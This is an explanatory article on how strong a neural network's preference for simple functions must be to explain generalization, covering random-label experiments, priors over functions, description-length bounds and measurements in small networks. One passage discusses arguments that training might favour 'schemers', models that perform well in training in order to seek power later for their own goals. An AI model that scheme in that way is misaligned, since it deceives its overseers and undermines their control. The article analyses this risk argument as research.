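# How strong a simplicity bias is needed to explain generalization in overparameterized networks

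## Why does a network that can fit anything need a preference among functions?

An artificial neural network is a formula that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "frog", using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Engineers train it on labeled examples with a procedure called stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. The aim is generalization, which means correct outputs on inputs outside the training set. Most modern networks are overparameterized, meaning they have enough weights to fit their training examples in many different ways, even when the labels are random. Trained networks usually get new inputs right, even though most of the ways to fit the training examples would get them wrong.

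One explanation for why these networks generalize is that randomly chosen weights tend very strongly to produce simple functions, and that training preserves this tendency. Researchers disagree about how strong the tendency has to be and whether the data or the training procedure also contributes to generalization.

### The random-label experiment

An older explanation of generalization is based on capacity, roughly the flexibility of the set of functions a learner can choose from. An inflexible learner cannot fit arbitrary data, so if it does fit the data, that is evidence it will also do well on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn give the exact result from statistical learning theory in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (2026): training error is guaranteed to be close to error on new data if and only if the set of functions has finite capacity, and the guarantee gets tighter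 as the capacity shrinks.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that account by replacing the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. They then trained ordinary image networks on these labels without changing the training settings. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights for 50,000 training images, fitted the random labels perfectly and scored 9.78% on test images, which is chance for ten classes. Trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted them perfectly but scored 85.75% on the test images. Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. The networks could even fit images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has a million or so images in a thousand categories, a larger Inception reached 95.20% training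 accuracy on random labels.

The network's capacity was the same in both CIFAR-10 runs, so it cannot explain the difference between them. If a bound on the gap between training and test accuracy depends only on the architecture and the optimizer, it must be the same for both runs. The gap was 90 points with random labels, so the bound must be at least that large, which makes it useless for the other run.

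Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the random labels also rule out a low *effective* capacity. If gradient descent could reach only a small part of what the architecture can express, training on random labels would visibly fail, and it does not.

The experiment also separates two questions that people often conflate. When Zhang and colleagues added two common remedies against overfitting, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, Inception's test accuracy rose from 85.75% to 89.05%. The much larger gain, from 10% to 86%, is the puzzling one, and the network achieved it without either remedy. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues call the large effect the first-order question of generalization (why do such flexible models generalize at all?) and the further improvement the second-order question (how can a model that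 already generalizes be made to do it better?). A simplicity preference is a proposed answer to the first-order question.

These findings are now a decade old and less surprising than they were. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces harmless overfitting with simple linear models, so the effect is not unique to deep networks. It attributes the effect to "soft inductive biases", meaning that the learner may choose from an enormous set of functions as long as it favors some over others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, draws a similarly limited conclusion from the random-label results. Deep networks may still generalize for good reasons, but explaining why requires something beyond the architecture's expressive power, such as the geometry of the data, a bias in the training algorithm, or a prior.

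### Seven yes/no inputs

An image network can compute too many functions to list, so Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a problem small enough that its possible functions could be counted. Their network takes seven yes/no inputs and gives one yes/no output. Seven inputs make 2^7 = 128 possible input strings, from 0000000 to 1111111. The network's outputs for these inputs, listed in numerical order, form a string of 128 zeros and ones. Here, "function" means that string, whatever weights produce it. There are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The network has two hidden layers of 40 units and about 2,000 weights, which is small by modern standards, yet Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that it can express almost all of them.

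Suppose a network is trained on a target function's outputs for 64 of the 128 inputs until it matches all 64. A function that fits these outputs can take either value on each of the other 64 inputs, so 2^64 functions (about 1.8 × 10^19) fit, and only one of them is the target.

If a learner picks uniformly at random among the functions that fit the training data, it has a 50% chance of being right on any unseen input, because exactly half of those functions answer 0 there and half answer 1. It is very unlikely to do much better by luck, since only about one in 220 billion of these functions gets 58 or more of the 64 unseen answers right. More data doesn't improve its accuracy on unseen inputs. Even with 127 answers revealed instead of 64, two functions still fit, and they disagree about the last input, so the learner still has a 50% chance of getting it right.

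A learner that can fit anything and has no preference among the functions that fit learns nothing about unseen inputs. Trained networks do learn something about them, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) says a recurring theme of recent work is that these networks do not behave as if they were choosing uniformly from a huge class of functions. Real networks can nevertheless reach functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay on AI risk, recounts work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a reward for doing badly on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted their training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on a test set.

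A preference among functions improves predictions on the targets it favors and worsens them on others. Averaged over all 2^128 targets, no learner predicts unseen inputs better than a coin flip. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their small network on random target functions, its errors were at least as high as the uniform learner's. A preference for simple functions can therefore explain good predictions only if the functions people want networks to learn are fairly simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that in the classical theory, low capacity provably keeps training and test error close. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function, so they treat "simpler functions predict better" as a substantive assumption about the problems at hand.

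### Prior and posterior

We can measure which functions a network favors before it sees any data by drawing its weights at random, for instance from a bell curve, and recording the 128-digit string it computes. Over many draws, the fraction that yield a function f estimates P(f), the probability that random weights make the network compute f. This distribution P is called the prior over functions. Many different weight settings compute the same function, and the settings need not be divided equally among functions.

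Training data S then rules functions out. The posterior is the prior restricted to the functions that fit, and rescaled to sum to one:

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits every example in S, and 0 otherwise.

P(S) is the prior probability of all the functions that fit the training data, which is also the chance that a single random draw of weights fits it. For the uniform learner with 64 examples, P(S) is 2^-64. A simple but impractically slow method called guess and check samples from the posterior without gradient descent. It draws new random weights until the network fits all the training data.

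A function either fits the training data perfectly or is ruled out, so the data don't change the relative probabilities of the functions that fit. If f was a thousand times as probable as g in the prior and both fit, f is still a thousand times as probable afterwards. In this idealized picture, any preference among fitting functions existed before training. How closely gradient descent follows this picture is an empirical question.

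### Description length

Consider the function "copy the seventh input". Listed in numerical order its outputs alternate, and the string begins

01010101010101010101010101010101…

"Repeat 01 sixty-four times" describes all 128 digits. Compare a string that came from tossing a coin:

11010001101110100000101101010011…

A random 128-bit string almost certainly has no description much shorter than the 128 bits needed to write it out. The description length of a function, K, is the number of bits in its shortest description in a fixed language. The pure form of this idea is Kolmogorov complexity, which Dingle, Camargo and Louis define in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (2018) as the length of the shortest program that makes a given universal computer print a string.

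No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Its value also depends on the choice of language, though switching languages changes it by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. This constant is negligible for very long strings, but it isn't guaranteed to be small compared with 128 bits.

Experiments therefore use a computable stand-in, usually a measure based on the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm of 1976. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, each made of the longest stretch that already occurs earlier plus one new digit. The sixteen digits 0110100010111100 break into seven words: 0, 1, 10, 100, 0101, 1110 and a leftover 0. The alternating string breaks into only three at any length: 0, 1 and everything else, because the rest copies what came before. Valle Pérez and colleagues count the words reading forwards and backwards, average the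 two counts, and multiply by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length, which is 7 for 128 digits. The alternating function scores 3 × 7 = 21 bits. The two constant functions score 7 by a special rule.

The stand-in has known limitations. The binary digits of π come from a short program, but Lempel-Ziv finds no repetition in them and rates them as complex. The score also depends on the order of the inputs, which is not a property of the function, although Valle Pérez and colleagues found the effect negligible for simple orderings such as the numerical one. They got similar results when they measured complexity by the size of the function's smallest logical formula. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the more basic objection that any practical measure is one computable description language among many, and that calling it a proxy for "the" universal measure of simplicity adds little. This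 objection doesn't invalidate the measurements, but it does mean that any number attached to a simplicity preference depends on the measure used.

In any description language, long descriptions far outnumber short ones. There are 2^K strings of K bits, so at most 2^K functions can have a shortest description of exactly that length. The usual estimate is that about 2^K do, so each extra bit roughly doubles the number of functions. Fewer than one in 500 of the 2^128 functions has a description at least ten bits shorter than the full 128.

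The Lempel-Ziv measure behaves similarly. Uniform random draws almost never produce a simple string, so Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Typical Strings*, used a sampler that moves through progressively simpler sets. For strings of 64 to 640 digits, they found that the number of strings at complexity K grows roughly as 2^K over most of the range, from two strings at the lowest complexity (all zeros and all ones) to a rounded peak where complexity about equals length.

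### The strength of a preference

All the pieces are now in place to say what "how strong" means. Suppose the prior falls with description length as

P(f) proportional to 2^(-aK).

The exponent a sets the strength of the preference, since each extra bit of description divides a function's probability by 2^a. At a = 0 the prior is uniform. At a = 1, a function whose description is ten bits shorter than another's is 1,024 times as probable. At a = 0.5 it is 32 times as probable, and at a = 0.1 it is twice as probable. Any prior of this form with a constant a above zero is an exponential preference. The theoretical support for this form is weaker, because Dingle and colleagues derive only an upper bound of this shape for input-output maps in general. Complex outputs therefore cannot be common, but some simple ones may still be rare.

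Dingle and colleagues acknowledge that even a large advantage for each simple function may not be enough, because there are so many complex ones. With a = 0.5, the alternating function, at 21 bits, is about 10^16 times as probable as any single function at 128 bits. But there are about 10^38 functions at 128 bits, so together they are far more probable than the alternating function.

The same exponent matters in a dispute about AI safety. Some researchers worry about schemers, models that perform well in training as a means to gain power later for a goal of their own. Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* examines the argument that, since almost any goal can motivate scheming, training could find a schemer whose goal is simpler than any honest model's. If a simpler goal shortens the description of the whole model by d bits, a preference of strength a multiplies that model's probability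 by 2^(ad), so the force of the argument depends on both a and d. A cruder version relies only on there being more possible schemers than honest models. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* answers that the same kind of counting would imply that a network can't learn four-digit addition from 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems, yet networks do. This is a fair objection to uniform counting. But if networks can learn addition because they prefer simple functions, the argument from simpler goals can appeal to the same preference, and judging that argument requires measuring how strong the preference is.

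## How strong must the preference be, on paper?

If the prior has the form 2^(-aK), a must be close to or above 1 whenever there are far fewer training examples than possible inputs. The derivation links the prior probability of a function to the number of examples needed to learn it, and adds up how much probability the prior gives to simple functions and to complex ones.

### The cost of the target

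Guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits all the training data, is simple enough to analyze exactly. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved how many examples it needs. Write f* for the target function, ε for the error rate we are willing to accept on new inputs, and δ for the acceptable chance of failure. If P(f*) is below 1/2 and δ is below 1/5, then any number of examples above

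( ln(1/P(f*)) + 3 ln(2/δ) ) / ε

gives a chance of at least 1 − δ that the resulting network has an error rate below ε. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only through P(f*).

The important term is the target's improbability, which in bits is −log2 P(f*). One bit is about 0.69 of the natural-log units in the formula. If the target's improbability is 1,000 bits, about 7,000 examples are enough for a 95% chance of less than 10% error. Doubling the bits roughly doubles the number of examples that is enough.

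The proof first bounds the number of draws that guess and check needs. Random draws produce the target about once in every 1/P(f*) tries, and the target fits any training set, so the procedure almost always stops within a small multiple of that many draws. Because the draws don't depend on the data, this is equivalent to choosing from a list of roughly 1/P(f*) functions fixed in advance. A function on the list with an error rate of at least ε matches one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and matches m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). Multiplying by the length of the list bounds the chance that any such function fits all m examples, and this bound becomes small once εm exceeds ln(1/P(f*)) by a reasonable margin. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* describes the list as an effective hypothesis class. Its limited length bounds the error, as limited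 capacity does in the older theory, even though the network can express nearly every function.

Buzaglo and colleagues also prove that, once there are enough examples, networks that predict poorly make up only a small share of the volume of weight settings that fit the data, and that this share shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. This is a version of the volume hypothesis, the claim that most of the volume of weights that fit the training data belongs to weights that predict well. The result holds only if the target's probability, P(f*), is not too small, and it doesn't establish how large P(f*) is. It also assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the target perfectly. If even the best setting makes some errors, the number of examples in their bound grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

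### A narrow network inside a wide one

Buzaglo and colleagues explain why the target can have a reasonable prior probability in a network with millions of weights, provided a narrow network can compute that target. They call the narrow network the teacher and the wide network that learns from its labels the student. Both have the same number of layers. Each weight in the student takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability.

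The student computes the teacher's function if some of its neurons copy the teacher's weights and the connections into those neurons from all the surplus neurons are zero. The weights that lead into the surplus neurons can then have any values at all, because nothing downstream depends on them. Each weight that must have a particular value adds log2 Q bits to the cost of the target, and each free weight adds nothing. Counting the constrained weights over layers 1 to L, with d for the student's widths and d* for the teacher's, gives

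cost ≤ log2 Q × Σ (d*_l × d_(l−1) + d*_l).

The student's width still enters here, multiplied by the teacher's. Many practical networks also multiply each neuron's input by an adjustable scale, and this makes the bound better for wide students, since a single zero can switch off a neuron's whole set of incoming weights:

cost ≤ log2 Q × Σ (d*_l × d*_(l−1) + 2d_l).

A student with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, one output and 16 possible values per weight takes about 4.4 million bits to write out. If the teacher has hidden layers of 20 neurons, its weights take about 10,000 bits. The target then takes at most about 92,000 bits in the plain student and at most about 26,000 bits in the student with scales. Both bounds are larger than the teacher's size but far smaller than the student's.

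Buzaglo and colleagues then calculated how small a teacher would have to be for the bound to account for the accuracy of familiar image networks on ImageNet. For ResNet-18, with a test error of 30%, the teacher would need to have one eighth as many channels per layer and about 241,000 weights. For ResNet-50, with a test error of 25%, it would need to have one twentieth as many channels per layer and about 159,000 weights. Nobody knows whether such teachers exist. Even if they do, ordinary training might fail to find them, because narrow networks are harder to train.

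More recently, Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025) counted constraints differently in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, which covers networks with smooth activation functions and noise-free numerical outputs. They use the dimension of the set of weight settings that reproduce the teacher, which is roughly the number of directions in which the weights can move without changing the function. When the number of examples equals the total number of weights minus this dimension, plus one, a randomly chosen network that fits them has an error of exactly zero. A larger network need not require more data, provided that its extra weights can vary without changing the function.

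### From free bits to a prior of 2^(-K)

These theorems measure simplicity by the size of a network. An example from the appendix of Buzaglo and colleagues connects this measure to description length. In the example, a string of 128 random bits replaces the weights. A machine reads the string as the description of a function and ignores everything after the first "END" marker. If a function has a description of 20 bits, including the marker, the other 108 bits can take any value. So at least 2^108 of the 2^128 possible strings produce this function, which gives it a probability of at least 2^(-20). Although all strings are equally likely, the prior over functions falls as 2^(-K), where K is the description length. This is a preference of strength a = 1.

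The preference comes entirely from the ignored bits. If each valid description corresponded to exactly one string, and each function to one description, then a uniform choice of strings would give a uniform prior over functions and the preference would vanish. An exponent *a* between 0 and 1 is the intermediate case, in which each additional bit of description uses up only a fraction of a bit of freedom. There is no general reason for a real network's weights to behave like the string with the marker, so the value of *a* has to be measured.

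### Adding up the functions

Suppose there are 2^K functions at each description length K from 0 to N, and that each has the probability

P(f) = 2^(-aK) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The 2^K functions of length K have a combined weight of 2^K × 2^(-aK) = 2^((1-a)K), so

Z = 1 + 2^(1-a) + 2^(2(1-a)) + … + 2^((1-a)N).

When a is below 1, the terms grow with K and the last few make up most of the sum. Z is then about 2^((1-a)N) times a factor that hardly depends on N, and nearly all the probability is on functions close to the maximum complexity. At a = 1 every term equals 1, so Z = N + 1 and a random draw is equally likely to have any description length. When a is above 1, the terms shrink with K, and Z stays below 1/(1 − 2^(1-a)) for every N.

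Mingard and colleagues regard the exact cancellation at a = 1 as one of the keys to the success of deep networks, along with structured data. The same threshold appears in the theory of computation. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) shows that a sum over all halting programs of a universal computer, weighted by length, converges for exponents of 1 and above and diverges below 1. The sum is finite at exactly 1 because no valid program is the beginning of another, which limits the number of short programs. At 1, the simpler count used here gives N + 1, a difference of only log2(N + 1) bits.

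The cost of a target with description length K* is aK* + log2 Z. For a below 1, that is roughly

(1-a)N + aK*.

The aK* term comes from the target's own complexity. The (1-a)N term comes from all the complex functions that the prior does not suppress, and it grows with the size of the problem even if the target stays the same.

This quantity has to be below about m, the number of yes/no training examples. To see why, let N be the number of possible inputs, as in the seven-input problem, where a function is a string of N = 128 outputs. After m of the outputs are known, 2^(N−m) functions still fit. Each has a description of at most N bits and so a weight of at least 2^(-aN), which makes their combined weight at least 2^(N−m−aN). The target's weight is 2^(-aK*). It can outweigh the rest only if (1-a)N + aK* is less than m, or equivalently if

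1 − a < (m − K*) / (N − K*).

When the target's complexity is much smaller than the size of the training set, the right-hand side is about m/N. So a can fall below 1 by at most about the fraction of all possible inputs that are in the training data.

The table illustrates the formula for N = 128 and a target of K* = 20 bits. Its values are calculated, not measured from any network. The right-hand column gives the share of random draws that can be described in 64 bits or fewer.

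| Prior | Cost of the target (bits) | Draws with K of 64 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 0) | 129 | 1 in 2 × 10^19 |
| Proportional to (K+1)^(-3) | 121 | 1 in 2 × 10^18 |
| a = 1/2 | 76 | 1 in 4 billion |
| a = 2/3 | 58 | 1 in 2.6 million |
| a = 0.9 | 35 | 1 in 85 |
| a = 1 | 27 | 1 in 2 |

(The uniform cost is 129 and not 128 because 2^K functions at every length from 0 to 128 add up to nearly 2^129, twice the true number.)

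With 64 training examples, a = 1/2 is too weak and a = 2/3 is barely strong enough. The threshold is near 0.6. A preference can be strong enough even when complex functions still vastly outnumber simple ones in the prior, because 64 examples eliminate all but one in 2^64 of the complex functions. Even at a = 2/3, the simplest function in the table's model is about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Mingard and colleagues estimate about the same ratio for one of their networks, which still produces mostly complex functions and generalizes worse than a network with a stronger preference.

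The threshold of 0.6 is also unusually low because the training set contains half of all possible inputs. With 20 yes/no inputs instead of seven, there are 1,048,576 input strings. If the training set has 1,000 of them and the target still takes 20 bits, a must be above 0.999. At a = 0.9, which looks sufficient in the table, the target's code length under the prior would be about 105,000 bits.

For photographs the number of possible inputs is astronomical, but the network's size still limits N. Writing out a network's weights describes its function, so N is at most the number of weights times the bits per weight, plus a fixed description of the architecture. The small Inception network in the random-label experiment had 1.65 million weights, or about 53 million bits at 32 bits each. Its 50,000 training labels, with ten classes, contain at most 166,000 bits. If the network could express 2^K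 functions at every length K up to that limit, a would have to exceed about 0.997. Lower precision, or many weight settings that compute the same function, would reduce this threshold, but 53 million is so much larger than 166,000 that a would still have to be close to 1.

Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee a low error rate. An unrelated function disagrees with the target on about half of all inputs, so each example has an even chance of ruling it out. A function that matches the target on 90% of inputs fits each example with probability 0.9, so ruling it out usually takes many more examples. This is why Buzaglo and colleagues' bound has ε in the denominator, and why the condition on a is a minimum.

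### Power laws in length and in rank

The second row of the table shows how little a polynomial preference in description length achieves. Under (K+1)^(-3), a 20-bit function is about 230 times as probable as a 128-bit function. But there are 2^108 times as many 128-bit functions. The preference reduces the cost by only 8 bits out of 129. For the 20-bit target to outweigh the roughly 2^64 complex functions that still fit after 64 examples, the prior would have to fall as about the 25th power of K+1, and longer descriptions would demand still higher powers. (A power law in some other quantity, such as the frequency of a pattern in the input, needs a separate analysis.)

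It would be easy to conclude from this that any power law is too weak, and that would be a mistake. Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions of their seven-input network from most to least probable and fitted the probabilities with

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2^128),

where r is the rank. This is Zipf's law, the pattern in which the second most common word of a language appears half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. It is a power law in rank. In description length it is exponential.

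If simpler functions always come first, the functions of length K come after roughly 2^K shorter ones, so their rank r is about 2^K. 1/r then becomes 2^(-K), which is a = 1. In general, a prior that falls as r^(-s) has strength a = s. The two descriptions also spread probability in nearly the same way. The fitted law gives the functions with ranks between 2^K and 2^(K+1) a combined probability of 1/128 for every K, and the table's model at a = 1 gives each description length 1/129.

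That argument depends heavily on its "if", because a rank plot shows how unequal the probabilities are but not which functions are at the top. Replacing the simplest functions with an equal number of complicated ones would leave the plot unchanged but remove the preference for simplicity. *Zipf's law and L. Levin's probability distributions* (2013) derives Zipf's law from Kolmogorov complexity by explicitly assuming that the rank order matches the order of complexity and that the probabilities follow the theoretical distribution in which an object's probability falls as 2 to the power of minus its complexity. A rank plot is therefore evidence about the value of a only alongside a direct comparison of probability with description length.

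### A floor, but hardly a ceiling

The argument so far shows only that a preference can be too weak, but the formula for the cost seems to imply that it can also be too strong. Above a = 1, log2 Z is small and the cost grows as aK*. For the 20-bit target, the cost is lowest just above a = 1, at about 26 bits, and rises to 41 bits at a = 2 and 60 bits at a = 3. If the number of examples needed really followed the cost, a learner with a = 3 would need more than twice as much data as one with a = 1.

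It doesn't, because the proof counts every draw, and a strong preference makes most draws repeats. At a = 3, guess and check would need around 2^60 tries to produce the target, but nearly all of them would produce the same few very simple functions. Drawing a function again does no harm once the data have ruled it out.

Counting distinct functions gives a much better estimate. There are 2^K* − 1 functions simpler than the target, and fewer than 2^(K*+1) that are no longer than it. If each has an even chance of matching each example, the expected number of wrong ones that still fit after m examples is below 2^(K*+1−m). With K* = 20 and m = 31 that is about one in a thousand. Longer functions that fit are more numerous, but for a above 1 their combined weight relative to the target is about 2^(K*−m)/(2^(a-1) − 1), which gets smaller as a increases. So about K* examples plus a small margin are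 enough to remove functions unrelated to the target, whether a is 2, 3 or 30. (To remove functions that resemble the target takes more examples, by the same factor of about 1/ε as before.)

A very strong preference makes a difference mainly before that point, while something simpler than the target still fits the data. After it, the learner gets the right answer at any strength above 1. Good generalization alone therefore gives little reason to choose between a = 1 and a = 3, but the choice matters for the argument about simpler goals. A goal that is ten bits simpler is favored by a factor of 1,024 at a = 1 and by a factor of about a billion at a = 3.

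### Always choosing the shortest network

As a increases without limit, guess and check becomes the rule of choosing, among the functions that fit the data, the one with the shortest description. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* that this rule works for neural networks when a short program generated the labels.

They define a small programming language with whole-number variables, addition, comparison, if-statements and for-loops. Any program in it can be converted into an ordinary feedforward network with the same outputs for all inputs up to a chosen size N (here the largest input, not a description length). A loop becomes many copies of one block of layers, so the network may be enormous. Its description is still short, because the language for describing networks has a symbol for "repeat this block k times". For a program with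 L statements and V variables whose values never exceed B, the network's description length is at most a constant times L³V² log B.

The rest of the proof is the counting argument again. The number of networks with a description of at most K symbols grows no faster than exponentially in K. The network built from the program fits the data, so the shortest network that fits can be no longer than that one, and both belong to a limited set. Two members of the set that disagree on a fraction ε of inputs will agree on n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. It follows that

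n = ( c L³V² ln B + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

examples are enough for an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where c is a fixed constant.

Their main example is recognizing prime numbers. The program for this has 11 statements and 9 variables, and its values stay below N² for inputs up to N. Given n random numbers up to N, each labeled "prime" or "not prime", and no definition of a prime, the shortest fitting network has an average error of at most a constant times (ln N)/n. A network that always answers "not prime" is wrong on only about one number in ln N, since that is the share of numbers that are prime. The shortest network is sure to beat it once n is much larger than (ln N)², which is only about 430 for numbers up to a billion.

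In practice the guarantee is much weaker than that figure suggests, because L³V² is about 108,000 for this program even before multiplying by the constant c. The theorem therefore shows how the required number of examples grows, but not how many a real learner would need. Chatterjee and Sudijono expect that a more careful analysis would reduce the dependence on L and V. They give no method other than brute-force search for finding the shortest network, and their theorem does not cover networks trained by gradient descent. It does show that an extreme preference for short descriptions is compatible with good generalization, which is what matters for whether a has a ceiling.

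If a fraction ρ of the training labels is wrong and the network must fit them all, it needs extra description length to store the wrong ones. Chatterjee and Sudijono show that the average error in this case is at most a multiple of ρ plus a term that shrinks as 1/n. The multiple grows with the logarithm of the largest value in the program, so the bound is useful only when wrong labels are rare. *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (2023) found similar behavior for shortest programs in general and calls it "tempered" overfitting, meaning that the predictions are worse than the best possible but better than guessing.

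A learner that can leave some labels unfitted has to trade mistakes against description length, so the weight on length matters even with unlimited data. In *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, Zhu and Srebro (2025) calculated the worst-case error with unlimited data for every weight and noise level. They built on Grünwald and Langford (2004), who showed that the standard weight of 1 does not always lead to the best achievable error and so appears to penalize length too little. With noisy labels, a learner can therefore need a stronger preference than the standard one in the worst case.

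## How strong is the preference measured in real networks?

Most of the direct measurements come from a group at Oxford led by the physicist Ard Louis. They suggest that *a* is close to 1 for very small networks with ordinary settings. When the group weakened the preference, the networks generalized much worse. Experiments on image networks are consistent with these results but don't provide a value for *a*.

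### Drawing weights and counting functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion sets of random weights for their seven-input network and counted how often each function appeared. They drew the weights from normal and uniform distributions of several widths, and the choice made very little difference. The ranked probabilities followed Zipf's law with no adjustable constants. If the law holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can test only about the first ten. A function that appeared only once may be far rarer than its count suggests, so Valle Pérez and colleagues left such functions out of their plots of probability against complexity.

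Those plots are what connect the ranking to simplicity. Every function with a high probability had a low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the points followed the upper bound that Dingle and colleagues had derived for input-output maps in general:

P(f) ≤ 2^(-aK + b).

Here a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure, but not on the function. The derivation requires the map from weights to functions to have a short description. A network meets this condition because "read the weights, fill in the network, evaluate it on every input" is a short recipe, however complicated the resulting function. The map must also be nonlinear, give the same function for many weight settings, and not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs like the digits of π. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider this last condition the least understood. Their evidence that networks meet it is that they found no function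 that was both probable and complex.

The bound implies that if some functions are far more probable than others, the probable ones are simple, but it doesn't prove that a network has a preference. Valle Pérez and colleagues saw the same pattern with other complexity measures, such as the share of inputs where changing one digit changes the output.

They also checked whether the network simply favors functions whose outputs are mostly zeros or mostly ones, which are easy to compress. When they used only targets with 64 zeros and 64 ones, test error still varied a good deal and tended to rise with the target's complexity.

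### Simple functions that almost never appear

An upper bound does not limit how far below it a function can lie, and some simple functions lie very far below it. In the preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) give an example with five inputs, where a string of 32 digits represents each function. The string 1001 repeated eight times represents the function that outputs 1 when the last two inputs are equal. This function is very simple, but it never appeared in 10^8 draws, and a network trained on 16 of its 32 input combinations predicted the others poorly. The same network could learn 0011 repeated eight times, which just copies the fourth input.

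Mingard and colleagues attribute these exceptions to weight settings that are themselves unusually simple. There are few such settings, so the exceptions have little total probability and hardly affect an average over random draws. They matter much more when we compare two particular functions. If the simpler one is an exception, the other could easily be more probable.

### Weakening the preference

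The 2018 experiments did not show whether the preference for simple functions causes good generalization or merely accompanies it. Mingard and colleagues point out that earlier studies usually could not change the preference much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible for the good generalization. They found a way to change the preference in networks whose units apply the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

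With small random weights, similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. With large ones, each layer magnifies small differences, and after enough layers two similar inputs give unrelated outputs. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. In the limit of infinite width, depth and weight spread, the output for each input is an independent coin toss, so the prior is uniform and a is 0. The spread of the random weights therefore works as a dial for the preference. (It hardly works with the more common ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero.)

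Mingard and colleagues used a network with seven yes/no inputs and ten layers of 40 units, and drew 10^8 sets of weights at spreads from 1 to 8. They measured the probability of each function and also P(K), the combined probability of all functions with complexity K. P(K) is much easier to estimate than the probability of a single function, because every draw adds to the count for its complexity level even if the same function never comes up again.

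At a spread of 1, P(K) was nearly flat, so a random draw was about as likely to give a very simple function as a very complex one, although complex functions are vastly more numerous. ReLU networks behaved almost identically. At a spread of 8, P(K) rose steeply with complexity, and nearly all draws gave complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that the network with a spread of 8 still makes its simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This is an extrapolation, since no function appeared twice in 10^8 draws in the preprint's plots for that network. They extended the rising line of P(K) down to the lowest complexity and divided by the number of functions there. The estimate implies that each of the simplest functions has a probability of about 3 × 10^-14, so seeing any particular one would take about 30 trillion draws. They checked the method with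 five inputs, where there are only about four billion functions. The simplest functions appeared in that sample, and P(K) rose exponentially.

In the toy model with N = 128, a ratio of 10^25, or about 2^83, corresponds to a ≈ 83/128, or roughly 2/3. At that strength, half of all random draws have one of the three longest description lengths. At a = 1, the ratio would be about 5 × 10^36. The value of 2/3 only illustrates the scale of the effect, because the toy model ignores the scatter below the bound and the peculiarities of Lempel-Ziv.

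Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors. On simple targets, the network with a spread of 8 made many more mistakes on the other 64 inputs and typically learned functions more complex than the target. The network with a spread of 1 typically learned functions simpler than the target. Its advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on the most complex ones. These results fit the toy threshold, which is a = 0.66 for a 31.5-bit target and 64 examples, about the value that the network with a spread of 8 seems to have.

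Louis notes in a commentary on the work that there are many versions of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The network with a spread of 8 also prefers simple functions, but too weakly. Showing that networks "prefer simple functions", even by 25 orders of magnitude, is therefore not enough to explain generalization.

### How close to 1?

The abstract of the 2023 preprint describes the preference as "strong enough to counteract" the growth in the number of functions. The abstract of the 2025 article says that it "exactly counteracts" this growth, which also rules out a preference stronger than necessary.

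The flat P(K) is good evidence of nearly exact cancellation, because it means that the average probability of a function falls as fast as the number of functions grows. This holds even if complexity isn't measured in true bits, but the units matter for estimating a. Lempel-Ziv stretches the upper end of the scale, where some 128-digit strings score as high as 179. Erturk and colleagues found that the number of strings grows roughly as 2^K over most of the range, which makes a ≈ 1 a fair reading, but a could differ somewhat from 1 because the growth is only roughly 2^K and P(K) is only nearly flat.

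In the toy model, P(K) changes as 2^((1-a)K), so if it varied by a factor of ten across 100 bits, a would differ from 1 by about 0.03. That difference hardly matters with seven inputs and 64 examples. But the same model with 20 inputs and 1,000 examples required a to be above 0.999, and we can't determine a that precisely from a curve that looks flat for seven inputs.

The flat curve also describes the average function at each complexity, whereas the bound describes the most probable ones. In the preprint's plots, the estimated averages lie below many of the individual functions sampled. Neither line gives the probability ratio between two chosen functions.

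The experiments also don't show what a stronger preference would do, because Mingard and colleagues could not increase it significantly. In their replies to the article's referees, they report that P(K) stayed approximately flat at spreads below 1 and, for ten layers, began to tilt noticeably only at about 1.5. They warn that too strong a preference would make complex functions hard to find. That is plausible, but they only compared a sufficient preference with weaker ones.

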